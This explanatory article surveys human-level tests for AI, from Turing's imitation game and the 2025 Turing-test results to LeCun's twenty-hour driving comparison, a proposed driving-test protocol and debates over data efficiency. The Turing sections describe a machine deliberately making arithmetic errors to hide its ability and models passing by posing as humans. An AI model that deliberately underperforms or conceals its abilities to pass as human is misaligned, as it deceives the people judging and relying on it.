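# Human-level tests for AI: learning to drive, completing a PhD, replacing knowledge workers

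## Where the idea of a human-level test comes from

A human-level test is an ordinary human achievement, such as learning to drive or completing a PhD, that researchers use to judge artificial intelligence (AI). The reasoning is that people do these things using a general ability, so a machine that does them may have one too. Human-level AI means AI that can do or learn the range of things people can. Authors differ on how wide that range is and which people they mean.

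Many of them call the same goal artificial general intelligence (AGI), a name with many competing definitions. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) used the term for systems with the broad range of general intelligence found in humans. It contrasted these with narrow AI such as Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov but could do nothing else without substantial reprogramming.

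### Turing's imitation game

The best-known proposal, and one of the oldest, comes from the British mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he argued that settling the question "Can machines think?" by the ordinary meaning of the words would come down to an opinion poll, so he replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In the version researchers usually run today, the interrogator talks to one person and one machine and has to pick out the person.

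Because the conversation is typed, the interrogator can't see or hear the players but can ask them about almost anything. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and the sum of 34957 and 70764. In his script, the answer to the sum comes after a pause of about thirty seconds and is 105621, which is 100 too low. Later in the paper he explained that a machine playing the game would make deliberate arithmetic mistakes, since perfect accuracy would reveal that it was a machine. So from the start, a machine did well in the game by seeming like a person, even where that meant hiding an ability.

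Turing also conceded that a machine might think in a very unhuman way and play badly. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, he considered doing well in the game sufficient for thinking but not necessary, so the game was not a definition of thinking. He predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questions.

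### The 2025 result

In March 2025, two cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego reported that a machine had passed the Turing test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) gave each interrogator five minutes to chat with a person and an AI system side by side on a split screen. Interrogators took GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI, for the human in 73% of its games, more than the 50% expected from guessing. The same interrogators took ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, for the human only 23% of the time.

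The game is easier for the machine when the interrogator meets a single partner and decides whether it is human, because with two partners side by side the machine has to be chosen over an actual person. Jones and Bergen (2024) used the single-partner version in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* and found that people judged GPT-4 human 54% of the time and real humans 67% of the time.

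The 73% also depended on GPT-4.5's instructions. The researchers had told it to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. When they told it only to convince the interrogator that it was human, with some background on the game and recent news, its share fell to 36%. The peer-reviewed paper, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), adds a repeat with fifteen-minute conversations. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers used GPT-5 with the same persona, and interrogators chose it as the human 59% of the time.

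Interrogators mostly made small talk, which came up in 61% of the five-minute games. Questions testing knowledge and reasoning, the kind Turing had imagined, came up in 12%. When interrogators explained their verdicts, they most often cited their partner's writing style, and one of the more reliable signs of a real human was not knowing something. Bergen remarked in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models won because they made mistakes as a human would, which Turing had anticipated seventy-five years earlier with the incorrect sum in his example.

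Jones and Bergen therefore suggest that the game tests humanlikeness more than intelligence. They add that simple tricks cannot explain the whole result, because the model had to seem more human than the real person beside it. This is a good argument about conversation but a weaker one about intelligence in general, since few interrogators probed for intelligence. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), which tested a model in Finnish, notes in its introduction that other versions of the experiment have produced different results and that the outcome depends on more than the model.

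### Why conversation stopped being enough

Critics had argued for decades that passing the Turing test would prove little. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026) traces to 1981 the criticism that success may reflect human cultural and stylistic habits rather than general capability. Critics could also point to ELIZA, a very simple program that people had already credited with humanlike qualities. Later, some designers built programs specifically to fool the judges. *Can I say, now machines can think?* (2023) describes Eugene Goostman, a 2014 chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy and supposedly passed. That persona gave judges a reason to excuse both clumsy English and patchy knowledge.

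Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, argues that the usual criticisms of the test derive largely from how Joseph Weizenbaum, ELIZA's author, reinterpreted it. One criticism he rejects is that the test makes a poor benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing systems). He may well be right about Turing's 1950 paper, but researchers who wanted to know how far machines had progressed still needed something else to measure.

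### Lists of human achievements

People told Turing that no machine would ever be kind, fall in love, enjoy strawberries and cream, learn from experience or do something really new. He thought they were generalising from the machines they had seen, each built for a narrow purpose. Later researchers drew up similar lists, but treated the items as targets rather than objections.

Nils Nilsson, one of the field's early leaders, had argued in 2005 that human-level AI would imply the automation of most paid tasks. Adams and colleagues took this as their goal and described seven scenarios for measuring progress towards it, among them learning unfamiliar video games and working through a school reading curriculum. In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, gathered four candidate definitions of AGI.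 MIRI's *What is AGI?* puts them in what he took to be rising order of difficulty:

1. The Turing test, on the expected terms of a $100,000 prize offered by Hugh Loebner: fool half the judges in a thirty-minute conversation that includes sound and images.
2. The coffee test: a robot goes into an average American house and makes coffee.
3. The robot college student: a robot enrols at a university, takes classes as people do and gets its degree.
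4. The employment test, from Nilsson: AI programs become able to do economically important jobs.

Muehlhauser leaned towards the fourth. The ranking was a guess, and he said so. (The 2025 result does not meet even the first item as he wrote it, because those conversations were shorter and consisted only of text.)

He also warned that a machine may find a shortcut to an achievement that takes general ability in a person. In 1958 Allen Newell and his co-authors wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort, but machines went on to beat every human player without having general intelligence. He thought that in the 1960s he might have taken a driverless car as a sign that AGI had arrived, yet Google built one partly by mapping the roads in great detail beforehand. Newell's group had seen the possibility of such shortcuts themselves, and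 compared it to the wheel, which does the work of a leg by quite different means.

Grace (2016) asked readers of AI Impacts, a project that studies the future course of AI, for concrete tasks that AI could not yet do. The tasks were for a survey asking AI researchers when AI would be able to do each one. She wanted tasks from many subfields, some nearly achievable and some very hard, and preferred those close to existing narrow projects because they are easier to think about. Her examples included assembling any LEGO set from its instructions and winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. No single task was supposed to show human-level AI. One reader replied that asking when one system could do several of the tasks would be more informative, since separate systems might manage each of them years earlier.

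### What a test has to fix

Most human-level tests began as thought experiments without a protocol. Turing wrote that he was asking "whether there are imaginable computers which would do well" at his game. *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) points out that he also kept changing the game's conditions, making the second player a man, a woman or another machine. He spoke of doing the experiment one day, but he never settled who the interrogators should be or how much they should know. The coffee test is one sentence long, which is too little detail to settle the arguments it starts. Adams and colleagues warned that unless researchers specify the system, the task and its surroundings, they may get a convincing demonstration that nobody else can repeat or compare with anything.

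A test designer must decide five things: the task, what the learner may know beforehand, how much it may practise, the pass mark and how much help it may have. For example, one reader of Grace proposed that a machine should learn the card game Hearts by watching. It would know only which cards the pack contains, how people had played them and what they had scored. From that, it would have to learn to beat an amateur who plays weekly with friends.

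Even the task has two parts, working out the rules and playing well, and the machine could do the first without the second.

The test also depends on prior knowledge, which is everything a learner brings to a new task from evolution, earlier experience or earlier training. A person watching Hearts has probably played other card games. A language model's pretraining, the first, broad stage of training on very large amounts of data, almost certainly included the rules of Hearts. Watching the game would then test very little of the model's ability to learn, so a careful tester would invent a new game. The tester would also have to decide whether to allow fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more specific set of data, or require a zero-shot attempt, with no training specific to the task.

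The proposal does not specify how much practice the learner gets. A test that allows ten recorded games is very different from one that allows ten million, because only the first requires high sample efficiency, the ability to reach a given level with little data or practice. A stricter item on Grace's own list requires a system to watch a person play a computer game about five times and then do as well as human novices, with no further training on that game. Some systems can also practise inside a world model, a learned model that predicts what will happen next, and a tester has to decide whether such practice counts.

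Setting a pass mark means choosing which humans set the standard and how reliably the machine must match them. Hearts involves luck, so one win over a weekly player shows little. In the Turing experiments, GPT-4.5 without its persona won 36% of its games, so interrogators were right 64% of the time. That is within Turing's forecast of no more than 70%, which some people have treated as a pass mark, but well above the 50% that would make machine and human indistinguishable. Some measures include reliability in their definition. A time horizon, for instance, is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans.

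Nobody helps the Hearts player by explaining the rules or answering questions. Present-day AI systems usually get help from a harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions, and a good harness can raise a score a great deal. The persona was this kind of help. Jones and Bergen argue that it does not spoil the result, because every AI system needs some instructions. They also admit that the models could not easily work out for themselves how to seem human, and that the human players might have caught up if someone had coached them too.

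### Skill, learning and substitution

These decisions depend on what the tester wants to find out. A test of skill shows whether a system can do something, regardless of how it gained the ability. A program would pass if it played Hearts well after a million practice games. A test of learning shows how quickly a system can learn to do something, so the million games would count against it. A test of substitution shows whether a system can take a person's place. To replace a player at a weekly Hearts evening, it would have to turn up, keep score, get on with the other players and remember next month what happened this month. Remembering in this way takes continual learning, which means keeping and building on what one learns during use, as an employee does over months.

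Deep Blue was skilled at chess but could not have learned draughts. Jones and Bergen call the Turing test a measure of "substitutability", though their models took the place of a stranger in a short chat. Nilsson wanted systems that could both learn and substitute for people, so that people could teach them to do any of thousands of jobs.

The main proposals since Turing divide along these lines:

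- Learning to drive in about twenty hours of practice is a test of learning.
- Making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen is a test of skill, in a place the robot has never seen.
- Earning a degree or completing a PhD combines learning with skill, over years.
- Doing a knowledge worker's tasks is a test of skill, one piece of work at a time.
- Replacing the worker is a test of substitution, and its usual standard is the drop-in remote worker, an AI that a firm could hire like a remote employee to do the whole job without special arrangements.
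- Checklists for settling bets and forecasts mostly combine several tests of skill.
- Purpose-built tests try to measure learning and ability directly, without borrowing a milestone from human life.

Each of these tests raises the same question of construct validity as the Turing test, which is whether a test measures the quality people say it measures. Ordinary benchmarks also saturate, meaning that top scores become so high that the benchmark no longer distinguishes one system from another.

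## Learning to drive in about twenty hours

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, often uses learning to drive to show how far machines are from human-level AI. He argues that a teenager learns in about twenty hours, while self-driving systems need vastly more experience and still drive less reliably. He uses the comparison as an argument about how machines learn and has not set out rules for a test.

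### LeCun's claim

In 2018 Yann LeCun put the figure at fifteen hours. His chapter in the interview book *Architects of Intelligence*, O'Reilly's *Yann LeCun*, opens with his claim that a person can learn to drive in that time "without crashing into anything", while a machine would have to drive off cliffs 10,000 times before it worked out how not to. He was talking about reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives rewards or penalties, and gradually favours the actions that score well. The cliffs are an exaggeration, but a system that learns only by trial and error has no reason to avoid a cliff until something bad has happened there.

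By February 2022 the figure given for learning to drive was about twenty hours. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) compares a teenager who has never sat behind a steering wheel with the best autonomous driving systems of the time. Those systems needed millions or billions of pieces of labelled data and millions of practice runs in virtual environments, and they were still less reliable than human drivers.

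LeCun made the same comparison at the India AI Impact Summit on 19 February 2026. *Yann LeCun Says LLMs Are 'Incredibly' Useful* (Gairola, 2026) reports that he accepted that AI could pass the bar exam and excel in mathematics olympiads, but said that no car could teach itself to drive in twenty hours as a 17-year-old can. "We're missing something big," he added. In April, in his slides for a lecture at Brown University, *World Models*, LeCun (2026) repeated the example of the 17-year-old and asked where his fully self-driving car was.

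He went further in a talk at ETH Zürich, also called *World Models* (2026), which appeared online in June. He defined intelligence as the ability to learn to drive in about twenty hours, or to learn any new task with very little training. A few minutes earlier he had said "a few hours of practice", so twenty is a round number, not a measurement.

He also told the Zürich audience that engineers could probably build a machine for any single task, including driving, if they spent enough on it. On this view, driving well proves little about a car's intelligence, and the important measure is how much practice it needed.

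### What he thinks is missing

LeCun concludes that current methods lack something basic, which he thinks is a learned world model. Meta's example is a teenager who has never driven on snow but knows that it is slippery, and so can predict, without having to skid first, that driving aggressively will cause a skid. LeCun believes that people pick up most of this knowledge as babies, largely by watching.

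In his design, a car would use such predictions to plan. A perception module turns what the sensors detect into a compact description of the present situation, $s_0$. The planner proposes a series of actions, $a_0, \dots, a_{T-1}$, such as braking or turning the wheel. The world model $W$ predicts the situation after each action, so that $s_{t+1} = W(s_t, a_t)$. The planner then searches for the actions that give the lowest total cost:

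$$C_{\text{task}}(s_T) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} C_{\text{guard}}(s_t)$$

The first term is high if the car ends up somewhere other than its destination. The second adds a penalty for every predicted situation that breaks a safety rule. A car with a good model could therefore predict that it would go over the cliff, calculate a very high total, and choose a different action.

LeCun wants the model to predict these compact descriptions, not the pictures. A driver has to anticipate what nearby cars will do but can ignore how each leaf moves on roadside trees. When LeCun and his colleagues trained an early system to predict every pixel of short videos, its predictions came out blurry because it averaged everything that might happen next. His alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), can leave out details that nobody could predict.

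This is a plausible diagnosis, but the driving comparison can't establish it. The comparison shows that people need less practice, which could have several causes, including how much a teenager already knows. LeCun's Brown slides list experiments in which robots plan with a world model, but no car that learned to drive with one. In Zürich he described planning at several levels of detail, from a whole journey down to single movements, as an unsolved problem. He also has a commercial interest in the answer, as executive chairman of AMI Labs, which builds world models. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* put the company's first funding round at a reported $1 billion.

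### How long people take

British learners report spending much longer than twenty hours. The Department for Transport's *Introducing a minimum learning period for learner drivers (category B driving licence)* (2026) draws on several studies that asked new drivers how long they spent learning. The averages ranged from 37 to 52 hours with an instructor, plus 13 to 20 hours with family and friends. Together, that is between 50 and 72 hours, although the department warns that individuals probably varied a great deal.

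The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which runs the driving test, used to publish its own average. The insurer Collingwood's *How Many Hours of Practice Do You Really Need* quotes it as 45 hours of lessons and 22 of private practice. DVSA explained in *Consultation launched on introducing a Minimum Learning Period* that it had removed the average while the government consulted on setting a minimum. For now, British law requires no minimum number of hours, so a quick learner could pass after twenty, though the average learner takes about three times as long.

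Most American states use graduated licensing, in which a new driver practises under supervision for some months, then drives alone with restrictions before getting a full licence. According to the Department for Transport, 40 to 50 supervised hours is the norm in North America. Kentucky requires 60 hours, including ten at night. Professional lessons make up only about six hours of the total, and parents usually supervise the rest. But these rules are a poor guide to how long learning takes. Simons-Morton and Ehsani (2016) note in *Learning to Drive Safely* that the usual American recommendation is 50 hours and that no body of evidence supports that amount or the higher ones used elsewhere.

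### What twenty hours buys

Novices learn to handle a car quickly. Simons-Morton and Ehsani cite one of the few studies on the subject, which found that most learn to steer, stop smoothly, stay in lane, reverse and turn reasonably well in about six hours. A person with twenty hours of practice should therefore be able to control the car in simple conditions.

Judgement takes longer to learn. A driver has to estimate how fast another car is approaching, guess what its driver intends and decide when to pull out, all while watching the road. Researchers don't know how much practice these skills need. The syllabus in DVSA's *Driving skills* (2026) lists 27 skills in eight groups, from the basics through junctions and driving conditions to driving independently.

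The learner also has help from an adult in the passenger seat. Simons-Morton and Ehsani describe how instructors and parents "co-drive" by telling the novice when to slow down, pointing out a pedestrian who might step into the road, and stopping the novice from answering the phone. This keeps the crash rate very low during supervised practice, but the novice makes few of the important decisions alone. The adult's help is therefore part of the reason people can learn without crashing into anything, as LeCun says they do.

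Teenagers have their highest crash rates immediately after they start driving alone, and crashes fall by 40% after 18 months, according to the review of earlier research in *HazAPP* (O'Neal, Mucciolo and colleagues, 2026). More than 45% of novice crashes happen because the driver fails to anticipate and respond to a hazard. Simons-Morton and Ehsani report that improvement is fastest in the first six months and the first 1,000 miles.

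People vary widely around those averages. In one study of 42 newly licensed teenagers, about a third had few or no crashes and near-crashes over 18 months. Another third began with a high rate that fell sharply after about six months, and the rest had a high rate that did not fall.

British casualty figures show a similar pattern by age. In 2024, 127 car drivers aged 17 to 24 died or were seriously injured for every billion miles the age group drove, compared with 24 among drivers aged 56 to 60. Age and inexperience both contribute to that gap, and the Department for Transport can't separate their effects because its collision records don't show how long each driver has held a licence.

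Interviews give a better idea of what new drivers still can't do. For *Why do drivers become safer over the first three months of driving?*, Day, Thompson and colleagues (2018) interviewed 13 British teenagers roughly one, two and three months after they passed their tests. In the first weeks, most had trouble with basic control, such as changing gear and positioning the car, and many worried about stalling. Some were unsure where to look at junctions and roundabouts, and many stuck to routes they knew. Seven said that changing to a different car had set them back, and one compared it to learning to drive again. Within two months, all the teenagers felt that their handling of the car had improved with practice.

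More supervised practice may not be enough to close this gap. The Department for Transport describes a study of American states that had introduced minimum supervised hours. The pooled results showed no significant effect on fatal crash rates among 16- and 17-year-olds. Simons-Morton and Ehsani argue that novices have to work out some things for themselves, such as how to divide their attention when nobody is telling them to look up.

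After LeCun's twenty hours, a person can handle a car with help, but most people need far longer to become safe alone. Correcting the number hardly weakens his argument, though. Suppose a person spends 70 hours learning and then drives the first 1,000 miles alone, which takes about 33 hours at an average of 30 miles an hour. The total is roughly 100 hours. LeCun said in Zürich that self-driving companies have millions of hours of training data, which is still more than ten thousand times as much.

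### What machines have learned

A machine has learned one small part of driving in much less than twenty hours. In 2018 the British company Wayve published *Learning to Drive in a Day*, an experiment in which a car's neural network started from random settings and received images from a single camera. Its reward was the distance the car covered before the safety driver took control. After about twenty minutes of practice, the car could follow its lane along a 250-metre stretch of road.

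This helps answer the problem of the cliffs, because the car learned by trial and error without having to crash. A person intervened first, much as a parent does with a teenager. But following a lane is only a small part of the car handling that novices learn in six hours, and the experiment did not test junctions or other traffic.

Wayve's later results involve a system that can already drive. In 2025 the company took a model developed mainly in Britain to the United States and first tested it there without any American training data. By Wayve's own measure, the model did about five times better after training on 100 hours of American driving, and after 500 hours it was close to its British level.

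Wayve showed that a trained driving model can adapt to another country with a fairly small amount of extra data. This is valuable to a car maker, but the model was not learning to drive from the beginning. The fair comparison for its hundred hours is therefore with a qualified driver who moves abroad, rather than with a learner. Great Britain lets new residents drive on a foreign licence for up to 12 months without taking a test, and few people would need 500 hours to get used to driving on the other side of the road.

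Wayve then tested how widely one model could drive without any local training. *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) reports that the company took the model to 90 cities in Europe, North America and Asia in 90 days, without detailed maps or changes for particular regions. The model drove for more than 10,000 hours, half of them in dense urban areas. Wayve later expanded its driving to more than 500 cities.

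Of the first 90 cities, 62% were "unseen" in the sense that they were new to Wayve's test fleet, but the model had already trained on a little data from many of them, supplied by car makers or other companies. It had no data at all from only 14% of the 90, or about 13 cities. A person also supervised all the driving. Wayve's counts of cities and hours don't show how often the supervisor had to take over, which one would need to know to compare the model with a human driver.

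Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, instead uses several kinds of sensor and detailed maps. Its robotaxis carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, but only within areas the company has prepared. Waymo's researchers reported in 2025 that over 56.7 million driverless miles, its cars had 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers would have had on comparable roads. Such crashes are rare, so the exact percentage is uncertain, and the company produced the comparison itself. Still, the benchmark was the general driving population, a much harder standard than a teenager with twenty hours of practice.

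### Driving safely, driving anywhere and learning quickly

People arguing about self-driving cars often treat these as one achievement. The industry's usual scale of automation, from Level 0 to Level 5, helps separate the first two. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while a person supervises. At Level 3, it drives itself in certain conditions, but a person has to take over when alerted. A Level 4 car needs no human backup within a defined area or set of conditions. A Level 5 car has no such limits and can drive anywhere a person could.

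Machines can already drive safely in mapped areas, if Waymo's figures are right. Waymo's service is at Level 4. LeCun's complaint in Zürich was that robotaxis are "very heavily engineered".

No car has yet reached Level 5, the ability to drive itself anywhere. LeCun said in Zürich that the cars consumers can buy reach Level 2 or 3 at best, and The Next Web reported in July 2026 that he was still pointing to the absence of Level 5 cars. Wayve's tour is the best evidence here that one model can handle many kinds of roads, but a tour with a supervisor in the car can't demonstrate Level 5, however many cities Wayve adds.

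Companies also have not shown a car that learns to drive from little practice in the sense LeCun means. The 2018 experiment started from nothing but taught the car only to follow a lane. The American results involved ordinary driving, but they relied on a system that had already been trained to drive.

LeCun sometimes moves from one of these claims to another. In Zürich he went straight from how quickly teenagers learn to the lack of Level 5 cars, as if the first explained the second. It may, but either achievement is possible without the other. A company could reach Level 5 with a billion hours of data and still fail the twenty-hour test, while a car that passed the test could still fall short of Level 5 because, like some new drivers, it avoided unfamiliar roundabouts.

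### A protocol for a twenty-hour test

A workable test based on LeCun's comparison could have these rules:

1. **Human learners set the standard.** The organisers recruit 100 people aged 17 who have never driven, give each of them exactly twenty hours of supervised practice, and then examine them. The published averages describe people who had practised for much longer, so they can't show how many would pass at this point.
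2. **Developers declare all earlier training.** They may use text, images and video, including film shot from inside moving cars, because a teenager has spent years as a passenger. They may not use driving simulators or any recording that pairs a view of the road with a driver's steering and pedal movements. An independent auditor checks the training data before the first lesson.
3. **Practice means twenty hours in one car.** Failed attempts count towards the total, and developers can't combine the experience of several cars. Between lessons, the system may practise inside its own world model, provided it built that model from permitted data and its own lessons. The developers publish how much of this practice it did. Lessons may stretch over six months, which is the minimum learning period for under-18s in New York and California.
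4. **People and machines get the same teaching.** Instructors work through the DVSA's 27 skills and can speak to the learner or stop the car. Engineers can't rewrite the software, label the data or adjust the rewards once lessons have begun. The organisers record every prompt and intervention, so that they can see how much of the driving the instructor did.
5. **The examination takes place on unfamiliar roads.** Each learner takes a standard practical test on a route they have never driven, with ordinary satellite navigation and no detailed map. They then drive a different car in another town after dark. The supervisor stays silent, and having to intervene means a fail.
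6. **The machine repeats the whole course.** The developers train 100 separate copies from the same starting point, each with its own twenty hours of lessons, because a single success might be luck. The system passes if its pass rate is at least as high as the human one. With 100 learners on each side, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 14 percentage points, so a narrow result would call for a larger trial.
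7. **Successful learners drive another 1,000 miles.** The people drive alone, while the machines have a safety driver who acts only to prevent a crash. The organisers compare near-crashes, hard braking and sharp cornering.

The last rule does not rely on serious crashes because they are too rare to measure on this scale. At the British rate for drivers aged 17 to 24, one driver dies or suffers a serious injury about every 7.9 million miles, and 100 learners would cover only 100,000 miles between them. Hard braking and sharp cornering are a reasonable substitute. In the study of 42 teenagers, drivers who did these things more often tended to have more crashes and near-crashes, with a correlation of 0.60.

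The rule on earlier training would cause the most argument. Some developers would object that the rule denies a machine the driving data companies already collect from their fleets, while others might say that years of video give the machine more training than any teenager has had.

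## Whether the driving comparison is fair

No one has held a test, but critics of LeCun's comparison already object that it starts counting at the teenager's first lesson, after some seventeen years of seeing, moving, crossing roads and riding as a passenger. They describe driving lessons as fine-tuning after nearly two decades of pretraining. A self-driving system that starts from random settings has to learn what a road is from the same data it uses to learn to drive. The critics argue that most of the difference in sample efficiency would disappear if both learners had the same preparation.

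Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on the Dwarkesh Podcast, thinks a large difference would remain even if a teenager's sixteen or so years of physical experience counted as training data. In his June 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he wrote that Waymo and Tesla had still needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains learn, agrees that thirty hours of lessons and Waymo's entire data set are not comparable. In the version of the test he considers fair, any known general learning algorithm would spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, then get thirty hours in real cars with minimal instruction. Byrnes says that no existing algorithm would then drive like a person. If one could, he argues, somebody would have used it by now, because it would have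 been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did.

Byrnes's opponents don't claim to have such an algorithm either. One of them gave about a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, a game-playing system, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Two years of waking time is nearly 12,000 hours, about 400 times what Byrnes allows. So both sides accept that present systems learn to drive slowly, but they disagree about whether faster learning requires more computing power for familiar methods or something nobody has found yet.

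### Counting the hours

A person who is awake for 16 hours a day has been awake for 16 × 365 × 16 = 93,440 hours by the age of 16. The true figure is somewhat lower because small children sleep more.

The companies publish their totals in miles, so converting them to hours requires guessing an average speed. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) gives only the round number in its title, but El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports 271.3 million miles up to the end of June 2026. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* says the total covers only city streets, so 20 miles an hour is a reasonable guess.

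Tesla's much larger total comes from customers who use its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system while watching the road. Sina Auto's *特斯拉FSD行驶里程破百亿英里* (2026) reports that Tesla's safety page showed more than 10 billion miles on 4 May. Amar Ujala's *टेस्ला एफएसडी की बड़ी छलांग* reports that the total had passed 18 billion by November. About 60% of those miles were outside cities, so the assumed speed in the table is higher, at 30 miles an hour.

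| Fleet total | Assumed speed | Hours | Multiple of 93,440 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 200 million miles | 20 mph | 10 million | about 107 |
| Waymo, 271.3 million miles | 20 mph | 13.6 million | about 145 |
| Tesla, 10 billion miles | 30 mph | 333 million | about 3,600 |
| Tesla, 18 billion miles | 30 mph | 600 million | about 6,400 |

Tesla's totals fall within Patel's range. Waymo's are closer to two orders of magnitude above a teenager's waking hours than three. A different guess about speed wouldn't change that, because Waymo's cars would have to have averaged less than 3 miles an hour to reach 1,000 times the teenager's hours.

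However, a fleet's mileage doesn't measure how much data its developers train on. Tesla's counter adds up the trip distances that cars report when they park. It includes journeys on old versions of the software and doesn't show how much video the company kept or used. A few seconds of a near-crash may also be more useful for training than an hour on an empty motorway.

Waymo's total consists of miles its cars drove once they could manage without a person at the wheel, so it is a better measure of how much a trained system has driven than of how much driving it took to train one. It also leaves out simulated practice, which Waymo puts at tens of billions of miles. Twenty billion simulated miles at 20 miles an hour would take a billion hours, about 10,700 times a teenager's waking life. The multiple for Waymo could be about 100 without simulation or about 10,000 with it.

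Mileage is also a poor guide to what a system has learned. Tesla's supervised cars have driven about 66 times as far as Waymo's driverless ones. Yet Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026) reports that Tesla's robotaxis had driven only a million miles without supervision by early September. In December the company claimed 10 million robotaxi miles, but Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* notes that it was unclear whether all were unsupervised. Waymo's extra sensors and detailed maps probably explain part of the difference.

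The teenager and the machine also don't finish at the same standard. Waymo's latest report gives 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. According to Clubic, researchers at an American insurers' institute found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile over 50 million miles, although the overall crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than the human one. Some of the machine's extra experience therefore went into making it more reliable than the teenager.

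On the other hand, the teenager spent hardly any of those 93,440 hours driving, while the machine spent nearly all of its hours on the task. Patel is right that a gap remains even when we count the teenager's earlier years, but its size is much less certain than "3-4 orders of magnitude" suggests.

### What the teenager already knows

The best-known experiment on prior knowledge used a video game. For *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey and colleagues built a simple platform game with ladders and hazards, then redrew it to hide visual cues that people normally rely on, without changing the underlying game. Some versions replaced recognisable things with plain blocks of colour. Others made objects hard to tell from the background, or made things that behaved alike look different.

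People finished the original in about two minutes but took more than twenty when some of the cues were removed. Very general knowledge was especially important, such as expecting a scene to contain objects and similar-looking things to behave in similar ways. A program that starts from random settings doesn't have these expectations.

This supports the critics, but a factor of ten doesn't explain a gap of 100 or more. That factor probably underestimates how much prior knowledge helps, since the players still knew they were looking at a game, the keys moved a character and there was something to reach. Engineers also designed roads, signs and pedals for human eyes and feet, much as game designers draw ladders for people who have seen ladders.

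Patel has a good answer to the argument from prior knowledge. He argues that a language model has a great deal of such knowledge after pretraining but still needs hundreds of human experts to produce examples for each new professional skill. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. Similarly, Wayve's trained driving model needed 500 hours to adapt to American roads.

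Still, a company could manage with less data than it buys. Developers want reliable products, and buying extra examples often costs less than researching how to use fewer. Models can also pick up an unfamiliar notation from one example in their instructions, with no further training. The critics add that progress on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, shows that models can learn new patterns from a few examples.

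The gap is smaller or absent in controlled experiments. *Comparing Supervised Learning Dynamics* (Huber et al., 2024) tracked people and neural networks as they learned from labelled examples. The networks needed about as much data as the people. People could apply what they had learned to new examples straight away, while the networks first learned things specific to the training examples and generalised only later.

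*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, lists other like-for-like comparisons with similar results, including one between chickens raised in virtual reality and a neural network. Branwen finds this puzzling because networks that do well in narrow comparisons still need enormous amounts of pretraining data. For a driver, the delay in generalising could matter more than the average score, because each junction differs a little from the last.

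### Evolution and the size of the genome

Perhaps evolution did most of the teenager's learning over hundreds of millions of years, as a form of pretraining, and childhood only adjusts the result.

Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold it. He gives its size as 3 gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, while the parameters of a leading AI model, the numbers that training adjusts, take up terabytes. Measured strictly as information, the genome is only about 0.75 gigabytes, because each of its roughly 3 billion letters is one of four and so takes two bits. Patel puts the number of connections in the brain at 100 trillion. Even if the genome described only the brain, it would have about one bit for every 17,000 connections.

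So evolution can't have passed on a finished set of brain connections. Patel thinks it more likely supplied the equivalent of good training settings and goals, and that the brain does the detailed learning within a lifetime.

But a short set of instructions can still save a lot of learning. A preference for novelty, for example, takes little space to describe but affects much of what a child does. In a 2026 experiment, Lee and colleagues trained a language model on patterns generated by simple random rules before showing it any real text. The model then learned language about 1.4 to 1.6 times faster than one without this earlier training. The patterns contained no facts about the world, so the benefit must have come from general skills, such as inferring a hidden rule.

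This shows that compact knowledge can help, though a 1.6-fold improvement is far smaller than the gap in the table. Evolution may have produced much better habits than these researchers did. If so, part of what it contributed was a better way of learning, which Byrnes says current AI lacks.

### What a child sees and hears

People take in far more than words. LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old's eyes have delivered about 1,150 terabytes to the brain, based on 2 million optic nerve fibres each carrying 10 bytes a second for 16,000 waking hours. Measurements in guinea pigs suggest a rate nearer 10 bits a second for each fibre, and the two eyes see mostly the same scene. At that lower rate, and if the second eye adds only 20% more information, the total falls to about 86 terabytes. The text used to train the largest open language models takes up roughly 80 terabytes, so on this count the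 child and the model have received similar amounts of data.

Branwen considers the raw total meaningless because so much of it repeats. For example, a person sitting in front of a screen receives a steady stream of nearly identical images. Researchers who measure the useful content of a picture usually find only a few hundred or a few thousand tokens' worth, where a token is a word-sized piece of text that a language model processes.

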